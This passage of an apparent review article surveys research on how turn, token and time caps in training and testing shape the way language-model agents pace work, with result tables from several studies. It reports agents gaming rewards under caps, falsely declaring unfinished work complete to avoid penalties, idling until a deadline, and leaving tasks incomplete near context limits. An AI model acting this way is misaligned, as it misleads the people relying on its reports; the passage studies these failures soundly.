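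Training can also favour shorter answers when no answer reaches the cap. If wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, penalising wrong answers discourages length in general. This might explain why the models in *GlyphBench* that were trained on maths and programming wrote less despite their generous cap, although the researchers did not test it.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tests the penalty on truncated answers by comparing three versions of training with an 8K token cap. The first scored truncated answers as zero and penalised them as usual. The second left them out of the update but still counted them as zeros in the group average. The third left them out of both.

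Leaving them out of both stopped the shortening, so the penalty was a major cause of it. But the model then hit the cap more and more often. Its finished answers became more accurate while its overall training accuracy fell. The researchers regard this as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing what they wanted. Masking had the same weakness in the worked example with the 20-turn cap.

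When truncated answers were left out of the update but still counted in the average, the results fell between those of the other two versions. The accuracy of finished answers dropped sharply in the early steps, as it did with no masking, probably because the zeros left in the average still favoured finishing early.

When the researchers raised the test limit to 32K, all three versions were equally accurate on AIME 2024, and the version without masking used fewer tokens. The researchers therefore dropped masking and relied on later stages with larger caps to restore longer reasoning. Fu and colleagues, however, found a small gain from masking on long synthetic problems, where a short answer is less likely to be enough.

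## Experiments on turn caps and budgets in agents

An agent that works over many turns has more ways to save or waste its budget than a model writing one answer. It can pack several commands into one turn, skip a test, or submit a rough draft and repair it after reading the errors. Some researchers have raised the turn cap during training, as the maths experiments did with the token cap. Two studies from late 2026 instead varied the limit between episodes and told the agent what it was, to test whether one agent could learn to pace itself under different budgets.

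### Raising the turn cap during training

*AgentGym-RL* compares three ways of capping turns when training an agent that answers questions by searching. Under a fixed cap of 10 turns, reward rose quickly and then collapsed. Under a fixed cap of 5, training was stable, but reward levelled off. The best agent trained under a low cap that rose in steps. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy training signals, the difficulty of telling which turns earned the reward, and habits that coincided with success by chance.

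In the final tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rising cap beat one trained in the ordinary way on several tasks. It answered 38.25% of search questions correctly, compared with 34% for the other model, and completed 26% of website tasks, compared with 22%. The website scores are consistent with a set of only 50 tasks, which would make that gap about two tasks.

These results resemble those of Chen and colleagues, whose maths model barely improved when it trained at full length from the start. The results also suggest that a low early cap need not do lasting harm if training continues under a higher one. But the main text of *AgentGym-RL* does not report the turn limits for the final tests or whether the agent could see its limit, so we cannot tell from the scores how a trained agent uses turns beyond its training cap.

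Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Ten Turns* that low turn caps had held search agents back. Their main example is Search-R1, an earlier agent whose short runs they attribute to a training cap of around 4 turns. Given a question with four unknowns, Search-R1 did not break the question into parts, and it drew conclusions that its search results did not support.

The ASearcher agent was trained with a cap of 32 turns for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 128 turns for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion. Such high caps were practical because the training system updates the model as soon as enough runs have finished, while longer runs continue. The longest runs of the QwQ agent grew to about 40 tool calls after 200 updates, with occasional peaks of 70.

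The higher cap may explain the longer runs, but Gao and colleagues also chose harder training questions, which would lead to longer runs under any cap that left room for them. They kept 16,000 of 304,000 existing questions, removing those that an earlier model could answer with at most one search or got right at least half the time. By the end of training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models made only about six searches per question, which would have fitted under a cap of 10 but not a cap of 4.

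Differences in test scores are also hard to attribute to the caps. On GAIA, a set of hard research questions, the QwQ agent averaged 52.8% and Search-R1 28.6%. But another agent built on QwQ without further training scored 48.1%, so most of the gap probably comes from the underlying model. At 7 billion parameters, ASearcher averaged 61.0% on seven easier question sets and Search-R1 55.4%. That comparison is fairer, although the agents still differed in training data as well as caps.

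After training, Gao and colleagues also made the QwQ agent take a minimum number of turns before answering. Its average accuracy on three sets of hard questions rose as the minimum increased, so it had been stopping too early on some questions. The training cap of 128 probably did not cause this, since even the peak of 70 tool calls was well below it. An agent can therefore give up early even with a generous cap.

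The paper gives turn limits only for training and describes no turn counter in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether the agent could use more than 128 turns. The QwQ agent would also have had trouble counting turns itself, because it saw only the most recent 25,000 characters of its history. Once its history passed that length, it could no longer judge from the amount of text how long it had been working.

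*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a later account of ASearcher, states that the agent was trained without using commercial models for data or tools. The agent therefore did not learn to search longer by copying examples from a stronger commercial agent.

Later search agents have mostly kept the emphasis on long runs. *FALCA* (2026) describes MiroThinker-8B, which is trained to benefit from deeper and more frequent interaction, and DeepMiner-32B, which manages its context window so that it can search for longer. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares its 9-billion-parameter agent with three other models, including a later MiroThinker, under the same interaction budget. Although a shared budget is fair in one sense, it may favour whichever agent trained under a similar limit, and testing at only one budget cannot show which agent would gain most from extra turns.

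### What a fixed cap teaches

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested them at different turn limits. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises the program, for up to 10 turns. InterCode-SQL, which uses database queries, also allows 10. BFCL, which tests calling software functions, allows 24, and FrozenLake, a grid game, allows 70.

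In standard training, every episode had the full turn limit for its task. The prompt always stated the limit and the turns remaining. The tests set the limit to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum. Zhu and colleagues report Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which is higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

The table gives the results for the smaller model at the lowest and highest limits. It also includes a version trained with BudgetMix, which varies the cap.

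| Task and maximum turns | Before training, 25% | Fixed cap, 25% | BudgetMix, 25% | Before training, 100% | Fixed cap, 100% | BudgetMix, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

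Training under a fixed cap improved scores on all four tasks at the full limit. At a quarter of the limit, it gave no gain on InterCode-SQL and slightly lowered scores on the other three. The larger model's scores dropped more. Training raised its DeepCoder-MT score from 56.8% to 66.5% at the full limit, but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% at a quarter of the limit.

The tighter limits made some tasks impossible. In FrozenLake, for example, the goal may be too many moves away. But this cannot explain the losses on DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, where a perfect agent could solve every task in one turn. On the other two benchmarks, both the trained and untrained models were still well below the best possible score.

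These agents seem to have learned to rely on later turns, because a program that passed its tests at turn 10 earned the same reward as one that passed at turn 2. The agents did not learn to rush, and when the budget shrank, they did not change their approach enough, even though the prompt stated how few turns they had.

### Single steps and recovery from errors

Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing single actions. They took intermediate states from runs of the smaller model before and after training, let both versions act 16 times from each state, and scored the actions. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, given the turns remaining. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of tests that the submitted program passed.

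The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097.

With eight turns left, submitting a rough draft to find out which tests fail may be a good plan, so a lower score for a single program doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a worse decision. This might explain some of the decline on DeepCoder-MT, but not the FrozenLake result, because the value of a move there already takes the remaining turns into account.

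The trained model did better after an error than the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues created error states in FrozenLake by making a random move that took the player further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained model then chose better actions in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states. When both models continued from the same error states to the end, the trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake runs and 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT runs, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained model.

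Artificial errors may be easier or harder to repair than an agent's own, but a smaller check on BFCL used real ones. Zhu and colleagues collected 191 transcripts that ended in a failed tool call, about half from the trained model and the rest from the untrained one, and gave both models one turn to correct each error. The trained model corrected 41.4% of the errors and the untrained one 27.2%.

Recovering from mistakes uses up turns, so it helps less when the budget is small. This makes a fixed cap harder to judge. Training with plenty of turns may make an agent both good at fixing its mistakes and careless about making them. Carelessness matters most when an action cannot be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database record.

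Two other training algorithms, PPO and GiGPO, give the model feedback on individual steps as well as on the whole run. On FrozenLake, the smaller model scored about 38% at a quarter of the turns when trained with either method, compared with 28.7% with GRPO. Neither method helped consistently on the more realistic tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried using a strong language model to judge individual actions, but its judgments were also unreliable outside FrozenLake.

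### Varying the cap with BudgetMix

BudgetMix changes only the caps. Before each group of training runs, the trainer picks a cap at random from ten evenly spaced values between 10% and 100% of the task's maximum, so on a task with 10 turns, the cap is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. All 16 runs in a group get the same cap, and the prompt states it. A run that uses all its turns without succeeding gets zero reward.

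Giving the whole group one cap matters because the trainer compares each run's score with the group average. If half the runs had 2 turns and half had 10, those with 10 would usually score above the average just because they had more turns. The trainer would reinforce whatever they did, including slow starts.

Compared with a fixed cap, BudgetMix raised scores by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full turn limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. These averages cover both model sizes, all four tasks and the three training algorithms. At the full limit, the average gain was 1.3 points, which is small enough to treat as no difference. The quality of single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training.

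In BudgetMix, training with fewer turns did not reduce the agent's ability to use the full number. Similarly, Kimi Team found that alternating tight and loose token limits in Toggle caused almost no loss of accuracy. Both methods still reward long runs at least some of the time.

BudgetMix also treats the limit as Pardo and colleagues recommend for limits that are part of the task. With PPO, the learner assigns a value of zero to states where the turns have run out. With GiGPO, it compares two situations only if they have the same environment state and number of turns left.

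Very tight caps may contribute little to training on some tasks. Before training, the smaller model had a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts when capped at a quarter of the turns on BFCL. Most groups of eight attempts under such a cap would therefore give the trainer nothing to learn from.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained under one cap adapt badly to smaller budgets, and that varying the cap helps. They report no test above the training maximum, so their results don't show whether an agent trained at 10 turns would make good use of 50.

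### Stopping at the budget or letting the agent overrun

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested some budgets slightly above the training range. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, in which an agent writes Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. Separate versions had budgets measured in turns, app calls or tokens. They also trained agents with turn budgets on BabyAI, a grid game with text instructions.

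Each episode had one of six budgets, chosen at random. The prompt stated the total, and the environment reported the remaining budget after every turn. For the larger model on AppWorld, the turn budgets ranged from 10 to 29.

Lamb and colleagues use two measures. Budget utility is the chance that the agent solves the task within its budget. Natural compliance is the chance that it finishes within the budget when nothing cuts it off:

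$$U(b) = P(\text{solved and } C \le b), \qquad \text{Comp}(b) = P(C \le b)$$

Suppose that, out of 100 runs with a budget of 20 turns, 50 solve the task in time, 10 solve it late, 25 stop in time without a solution and 15 fail late. Budget utility, the share of runs that solve the task within budget, is 50%. Natural compliance, the share that stop within budget whether or not they solve the task, is 75%. An agent could therefore raise its compliance by giving up early or by declaring unfinished work complete.

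The researchers compared ten rules for scoring a run against its budget. They also trained a version rewarded for solving the task regardless of how much it spent. The table gives the rewards under six of the ten rules. The last column is mean regret, the average gap in budget utility between a rule and the best rule at each budget. It covers eight settings (four kinds of budget at both model sizes).

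| Scoring rule | Solved within budget | Solved at 1.5 times the budget | Failed at 1.5 times the budget | Mean regret, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget (Trunc) | 1 | Run stopped | Run stopped | 7.56 |
| Let it overrun for zero reward (Gate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| −1 for any overrun (Gate-Neg) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Penalty that grows smoothly after the budget (Sigmoid-Gate) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
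| Penalty that grows in a straight line after the budget (Linear-Mag) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |
| Straight-line penalty plus a learned penalty (Dual) | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |

All six rules give zero to a run that fails within the budget. In Dual, the learned penalty rises when the agent exceeds a given budget in more than 5% of runs, and falls when it does so less often.

The comparison between Trunc and Gate is the most relevant to how trainers use caps. Neither rule gives a success reward to a run that cannot finish in time, yet the agent trained under Gate, which could overrun its budget, did better. To explain this, Lamb and colleagues point to the text written after the budget runs out, which Gate keeps in the training data.

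Suppose one run in a group of eight succeeds within a budget of 10 turns and the other seven continue to turn 40. The average reward is 1/8, so each of the seven has an advantage of −1/8. Under Gate, training makes everything in those seven runs less likely, including the 30 turns after the budget. Trunc cuts the runs off at turn 10, so there are no later turns for training to make less likely. The agent also never goes over budget, so its perfect compliance in training does not show that it can stop by itself.

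Gate thus puts more pressure on the agent to finish than a hard stop does, and here the pressure seems to have helped. The budget was real, the agent could see it, and the measure counted only successes within it. The same pressure could be harmful if users were willing to give the agent more turns.

The hard stop saves the compute that turns after the budget would use. It might be the better choice if that compute went to more training, which the comparison does not test.

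The gap of about four points is also not large compared with chance variation between training runs. Most of the results come from one run per rule. When the researchers trained with two more random seeds, budget utility at medium budgets varied by around ten points for Linear-Mag but only a few for Sigmoid-Gate. The comparison of Trunc and Gate is more reliable than any single result because it averages over eight settings. Gate also came within two points of the best rule at 39.8% of budgets, compared with 20.5% for Trunc.

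### Hesitancy under a −1 penalty

Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, but its mean regret was 6.00 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make the agent hesitant near the limit, so it passes up some successes to avoid an overrun.

For example, suppose an agent with two turns left has a solution with a 50% chance of being right. Another fix would raise that to 90%, but there is a 25% chance that the agent runs out of turns first. Under Gate, submitting now earns 0.5 on average and attempting the fix earns 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Under Gate-Neg, the −1 penalty for an overrun lowers the fix's average reward by 0.25, to about 0.43, so the agent does better to submit the unchecked solution.

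Like any negative reward at a cap, the penalty also encourages agents to claim completion prematurely. In AppWorld, the agent ends a run by calling a function that marks the task as complete, so an agent without a solution can avoid the −1 by calling it before the budget runs out. Lamb and colleagues did not measure how often agents did this, and they inferred hesitancy from the pattern of scores without analysing what agents did near the limit.

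Penalizing turns before the budget ran out did not help either. Linear-Cost, which penalizes every turn from the start, had a mean regret of 3.75 points, slightly worse than Gate's.

### How the agents saved turns

Agents in AppWorld clearly saved some turns by working more efficiently. The agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had 10 turns and about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. The agent that earned reward only for solving the task made about one call per turn throughout. All the agents' prompts recommended combining calls.

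Combining actions can also mean that an agent observes its surroundings less often. In BabyAI, an agent can send several moves in one turn, but it does not see the result of each move before making the next. In one example, an agent with a budget of seven turns planned its route, made seven moves to a door in a single turn, and finished in four turns. If it had misjudged the route, it would not have found out until all seven moves were over.

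The agents also used more turns and tokens when they had a larger budget, especially on hard tasks. The number of app calls depended mainly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget. When Lamb and colleagues also counted late successes, the versions that used more turns and tokens generally solved more tasks. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues counted how often agents tested or checked their work, so both groups' evidence on rushing is indirect.

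### Budgets above the training range

Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model on budgets of up to 29 turns and the smaller model on up to 26, then tested both with up to 36. The better scoring rules kept their advantage at these unseen budgets, and their success rates tended to converge as the limit became less restrictive.

The researchers then tested the agents on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, which included apps the agents had not used in training. The larger model's budget utility continued to rise beyond 29 turns. This is the closest either study comes to showing that an agent can use more time than its training budgets allowed without further training.

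But 36 is only about a quarter more than 29. The researchers had also set the largest training budget high enough for 90% of an ordinary trained agent's runs, so few runs on normal tasks would have needed more.

The budgets in training were not always hard limits. Except under Trunc, runs could continue to turn 40 for the larger model and turn 50 for the smaller one. The agents had therefore experienced turns 30 to 36 many times, although Gate never rewarded a success that late. A budget of 36 was a new number in the prompt, but some training runs had lasted at least that long, so it tests whether the agent understands a larger number rather than whether it can work for longer than before.

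The third test used ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks, with budgets from 2 to 14 turns. The agents kept their advantage without retraining, and success rose with the budget before levelling off. Most of these budgets were below the smallest training budget of 10 turns, so the results are evidence about new tasks and short budgets, not long ones. The Python interface and the wording of the budget instructions were the same as in AppWorld, which probably made the transfer easier.

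The token-budget tests stayed within the training limits, and the BabyAI tests used only the six budgets from training, so neither provides evidence about budgets beyond the training range.

### Fixed hidden caps and varied visible budgets

An agent that trains under one hidden cap has little reason to learn to pace itself. In the earlier invented example, the agent trained under a hidden 20-turn cap still submitted its patch at turn 15 when its budget rose to 100 turns, although a patch submitted at turn 15 is right 40% of the time and one tested until turn 25 is right 90% of the time.

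With an even mix of 20-turn and 100-turn caps, testing every time became the better plan even for an agent that could not see the cap, with an average reward of 0.45. An agent that can see the cap can submit at turn 15 under the short cap and keep testing under the long one, which earns 0.65. The agent gains the extra 0.2 by using the cap to decide when to submit. Under a fixed cap it gains nothing by doing this, even if every prompt states the cap.

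The fixed-cap agents that Zhu and colleagues trained had often seen that only two turns remained, but only at the end of a long run, when they already had work to submit. In tests with a small budget, they saw the same number near the start. Knowing the limit was not enough because they had never practised on short episodes in training.

Varying the budget in training is also not enough if exceeding it has no consequences. One agent in the Lamb study earned reward only for solving tasks. It was given the same range of budgets as the others, but exceeding them did not reduce its reward, and it used roughly the same amount whatever its budget. The agents that adapted were told their budget, trained with many different budgets, and lost reward for exceeding them.

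Those experiments cannot separate the effect of training from that of the prompt, which also included advice on saving turns. The prompt alone did little, however. Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of the AppWorld tasks within its budget of 36 turns, even with the same instructions.

Training on varied budgets might still generalise poorly to much larger ones. An agent trained on budgets of 10 to 29 turns could learn not to hurry when it has more than about 20 left. Given 300 turns, it would probably behave as it does with 29. It would then avoid rushing, but it might not use the extra turns, because training never rewarded it for working that long.

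Teaching it to do so would probably require some long episodes, though not many. If one episode in ten had a cap of 300 turns and the rest had a cap of 30, ten episodes would use at most 570 turns, compared with 300 if all ten had the shorter cap and 3,000 if all ten had the longer one.

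## Tests that give finished models more time

Few researchers can afford to train a large model several times under different caps, but many more can take a finished model and change its budget, the budget information in the prompt, or the agent's freedom to stop. If the agent then does better, it had been leaving useful budget unused. Such a test cannot show that a training cap caused the habit, because the model's training stays the same.

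### Search agents that ignore extra budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 as agents that could search the web and open pages. The agents used ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls until it gives an answer. They answered the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which require persistent searching, 289 questions from a Chinese counterpart, and 200 exam questions that need a search.

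Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 13.8 searches per question on BrowseComp with a budget of 30, and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Its accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, a small gain given that the higher score varied by about 1.2 points across three repeated runs. Fewer than 1% of questions used up a budget of 50, so raising the limit above that could make little difference. According to the paper, the agent stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and it had no information about how much budget remained.

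The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which shows the calls used and remaining after every tool result. It also adds advice to the opening prompt, such as sending three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query when less than 30% remains. The experiments do not separate the effect of the call counts from that of the advice.

In the table's second test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview worked on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a budget of commands instead of searches.

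| Test | Budget | Calls used without tracker | Score without tracker | Score with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10 | 7.9 searches | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| BrowseComp | 100 | 14.2 searches | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 46.0 commands | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 53.6 commands | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At a budget of 100 searches, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three sets of search questions. The search agent was stopping with about 86 of its 100 searches left. The coding agent gained much more, but its limit was tight. Without the tracker it already spent 46 of its 50 commands, and 20 more commands raised its success rate by 26 points. At a budget of 50, the tracker raised success without increasing the number of commands, probably because better pacing let more agents finish a patch before the cutoff.

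The paper's fuller method, BATS, adds a written plan and a checking step. When the agent proposes an answer, a second prompt has a model compare it with each condition in the question and decide whether to accept it, continue on the same path or start again. After accepting an answer, BATS keeps making new attempts until one of the budgets runs out, and a model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

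With Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for ReAct. BATS used about 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with 10 cents for ReAct. When the researchers stopped BATS at the first answer that passed its own check, it scored 18.7%, so the later attempts added nearly six points. Some of that gain comes from having several answers to choose from, so a single longer attempt might not have done as well.

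### Early exits in older benchmarks

Researchers had already noticed agents leaving time unused on longer tasks. *MLE-bench* (2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions and told them to keep improving their scores for the whole period. Agents running in two harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, tended to end their runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes. In a third harness, AIDE, the model did not decide when to stop. AIDE kept prompting for a better score until the 24 hours were over or it had produced 500 versions of the solution.

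Some runs in *MLE-bench* were short because agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and the machine killed the process. A benchmark that records only how long each run lasted would count these crashes as if the agents had chosen to stop.

A few months later, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes a human expert at least several days per paper. Most models used their submit tool to end the run early, so the researchers built IterativeAgent, a version without that tool.

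The agents' work was unfinished. The best agent in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21.0% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. This does not prove that the agents could have done more. Removing the submit tool only keeps the run going, and a model that has run out of ideas may fill the time with small edits.

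### How much of a long limit recent agents use

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides much better records of how recent agents use their time. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, have limits of 4 to 18 hours. No task has a pass mark, so an agent can nearly always improve its score and must decide when to stop. The final score comes from hidden cases that the agent cannot test against.

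Across 2,912 runs of 14 models, 91% ended when the agent made its final submission, and 59% of all runs ended that way with more than a tenth of the time left. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time limit, the most of any model, and a model called Inkling used 8%, the least.

Cole and colleagues then ran six of the models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the original, and always stated the limit in the prompt. The table shows the results for three of the limits. A score of 0% represents the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result.

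| Model | Time used at 1/8 of the limit | Time used at the full limit | Score at 1/8 | Score at 1/2 | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 85% | 86% | 22.1% | 43.5% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 75% | 14.4% | 31.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 95% | 27.6% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 95% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 74% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 11.8% |
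| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 56% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% |

Every model scored higher with more time. The last doubling of the limit added 10 to 11 points for the two Claude models, although the shorter limit had cut off almost none of their runs. The models had stopped on their own, after using roughly the same share of whatever limit the prompt gave them.

To check that the stated time limit caused the difference, Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different limits on the same task. On a storm-surge forecasting task, it scored 7.1 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit, and worked for 3.4 hours instead of 2.3. Every run ended before its deadline, and 40 of the 48 runs with the longer limit took less than four hours. On the aircraft task, raising the limit from four hours to eight added 14.3 points, and raising it to sixteen added another 10.8.

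The researchers also read 720 of Opus's runs to find out why it stopped. On four of the five tasks, it usually looked up its deadline in the first or second step and stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full check, which is sensible under a real deadline. On the aircraft task, it stopped 15 to 20 minutes after the last of its twelve permitted test flights, often with hours left, because it could no longer test a change. Stopping then was reasonable, but in a typical eight-hour run it had used all twelve flights in the first 79 minutes. With sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart and kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one.

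Opus adjusts to the limit stated in the prompt, as agents trained with varied visible budgets do. This does not look like length overfitting to a hidden cap, which would make an agent stop after about the same amount of work whatever the limit. GLM-5.3 came closer to a fixed stopping point on the aircraft task, where it worked for 1.6 hours and scored the same whether the limit was eight or sixteen hours. But it stopped shortly after its last test flight, which explains the timing at least as well as a training cap would.

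### Asking an agent to work for a set time

An agent can stop before a time limit, so asking it to keep working for a set time is a more demanding test. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) removed the time limits from 222 tasks in 18 existing benchmarks and told agents to work for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested period each time.

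GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. When given the longest time requested for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of that time. When the requested time increased 16-fold, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times as long. On open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, the same increase made Fable work roughly eight times as long.

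An agent can run for the whole period without using the time well. The researchers reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks, running Fable in OpenAI's Codex and Astra in Anthropic's Claude Code. The gap in how strongly the two models responded to the request hardly changed, so the difference comes mostly from the models, and training is a plausible source of it. But the two companies' training may differ in many ways besides caps, such as length penalties and practice at following instructions about time. Fable also ran past the shortest requests 79% of the time, which a habit of hurrying would not explain.

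### Refusing the first "done"

Sending an agent back to work is the most direct way to test whether it stopped too soon. In one experiment in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, the harness responded to each proposed answer by reminding the agent that it had tool budget left and telling it to explore other sources. The run ended only after the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. This raised the accuracy of the ordinary ReAct agent up to a plateau, and agents with the Budget Tracker improved beyond it. Gao and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they imposed a minimum number of turns on their trained search agent.

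The wording of the reminder can give an agent information about its budget. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tests agents on security tasks with a budget of 2,000 turns. When an agent stops, the researchers remind it that it has budget left but don't tell it how many turns remain, so they can measure the effect of continuing without a countdown.

Sending an agent back to work does not always produce useful results. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write its report after one shallow pass. Adding advice to the prompt did not stop this. An outside loop that restarted the agent made it search for longer in both logged cases, but one of the two runs still ended with the baseline as its answer. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents writing a program for a graphics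 processor repeatedly declared their versions optimal and waited, despite reminders and restarts.

Cole and colleagues took 192 finished solutions by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to two tasks, designing concrete buildings and rearranging a program's code in memory, and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each solution. With a neutral instruction, 54% of the solutions got better and 25% got worse. The average change was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020, so the typical loss must have been roughly twice the typical gain.

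An agent could avoid those losses by keeping the old version whenever the new one was worse, but it could not tell when that was the case. The researchers also tried telling agents to compare every change with the existing solution and keep the original if nothing was better. The agents then resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but the share of runs that ended with a worse solution fell only slightly, to 23%. Across both instructions, 92 runs ended with a worse solution, and in 80 of them the score on the cases the agent could see had stayed the same or risen.

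On these two tasks, the original decision to stop was therefore reasonable on average. The test may understate the value of a longer run, because the new agent received the finished solution but none of the earlier agent's notes or reasoning. The new agent also started after runs of up to four hours, when further work was adding less to the score. In the full-length runs, the hidden score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of the run and by 2 in the last.

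### Sound and premature stops

An agent is right to stop early if further work probably wouldn't improve the result enough to be worthwhile. Leftover budget alone doesn't show whether that is the case, so some benchmarks also record what the agent left undone. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that follow a patient's case through a series of offices and records, with up to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended when the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 21% reached the action limit. In nearly all the runs that agents ended early, they had done some of the work. Agents also often reported that the case was complete when it was not.

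Those reports were premature completion claims, but the runs might still have failed with more actions. The paper concludes that agents mainly fail because they do not find the route to the outcome. An agent that has missed the right office may not know that anything is left to do, and a reminder that it has 100 actions left would not tell it where to look.

Agents also gave up much more often on the largest tasks. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counted failed final answers that agents submitted with less than a quarter of the work complete and more than 60% of their allowance unused. These made up 2.4% of failed answers in its 64K workload band and 47.5% in its 1M band, where a long allowance would have been most useful. The bands contain different tasks, however, so difficulty may explain some of the increase.

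In other tests, agents run out of time more often than they quit early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which sets long command-line tasks, timeouts accounted for 79% of unresolved runs. Even if agents behave identically, a benchmark with tighter time limits will have more timeouts and fewer early exits, so a comparison of the two benchmarks is weak evidence of which models give up more easily.

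Some models gain much more than others when a run that hit its limit is extended. *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that operate simulated devices, continued 83 truncated runs up to 50 turns. Success rose by 14.7 percentage points for Gemini, 3.1 for DeepSeek and only 0.13 for each GPT model. Agents in this test often kept going after they had done enough. At turn 10, the share of goals their actions had already met was 19 to 45 percentage points higher than the share they had met and stopped on.

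A larger stated budget can also lead agents to waste actions. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched a source that kept returning useless results, and the prompt stated how many actions they had. When the researchers doubled the budget from 8 to 16 actions, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to the failing source, but their success rate did not improve.

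## Observations of deployed agents

Some companies that build products on a language model publish reports of how it behaves in long sessions on real work. These reports rarely contain numbers or a control group, and the companies usually know little about how the developer trained the model. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It tended to wrap up its work when it estimated that its context window was nearly full.

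### Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its context window

Cognition, which makes the software engineering agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025) that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarized its progress without being asked and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task. Cognition also saw it take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete when it believed the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The company called this "context anxiety", a name Anthropic later used too.

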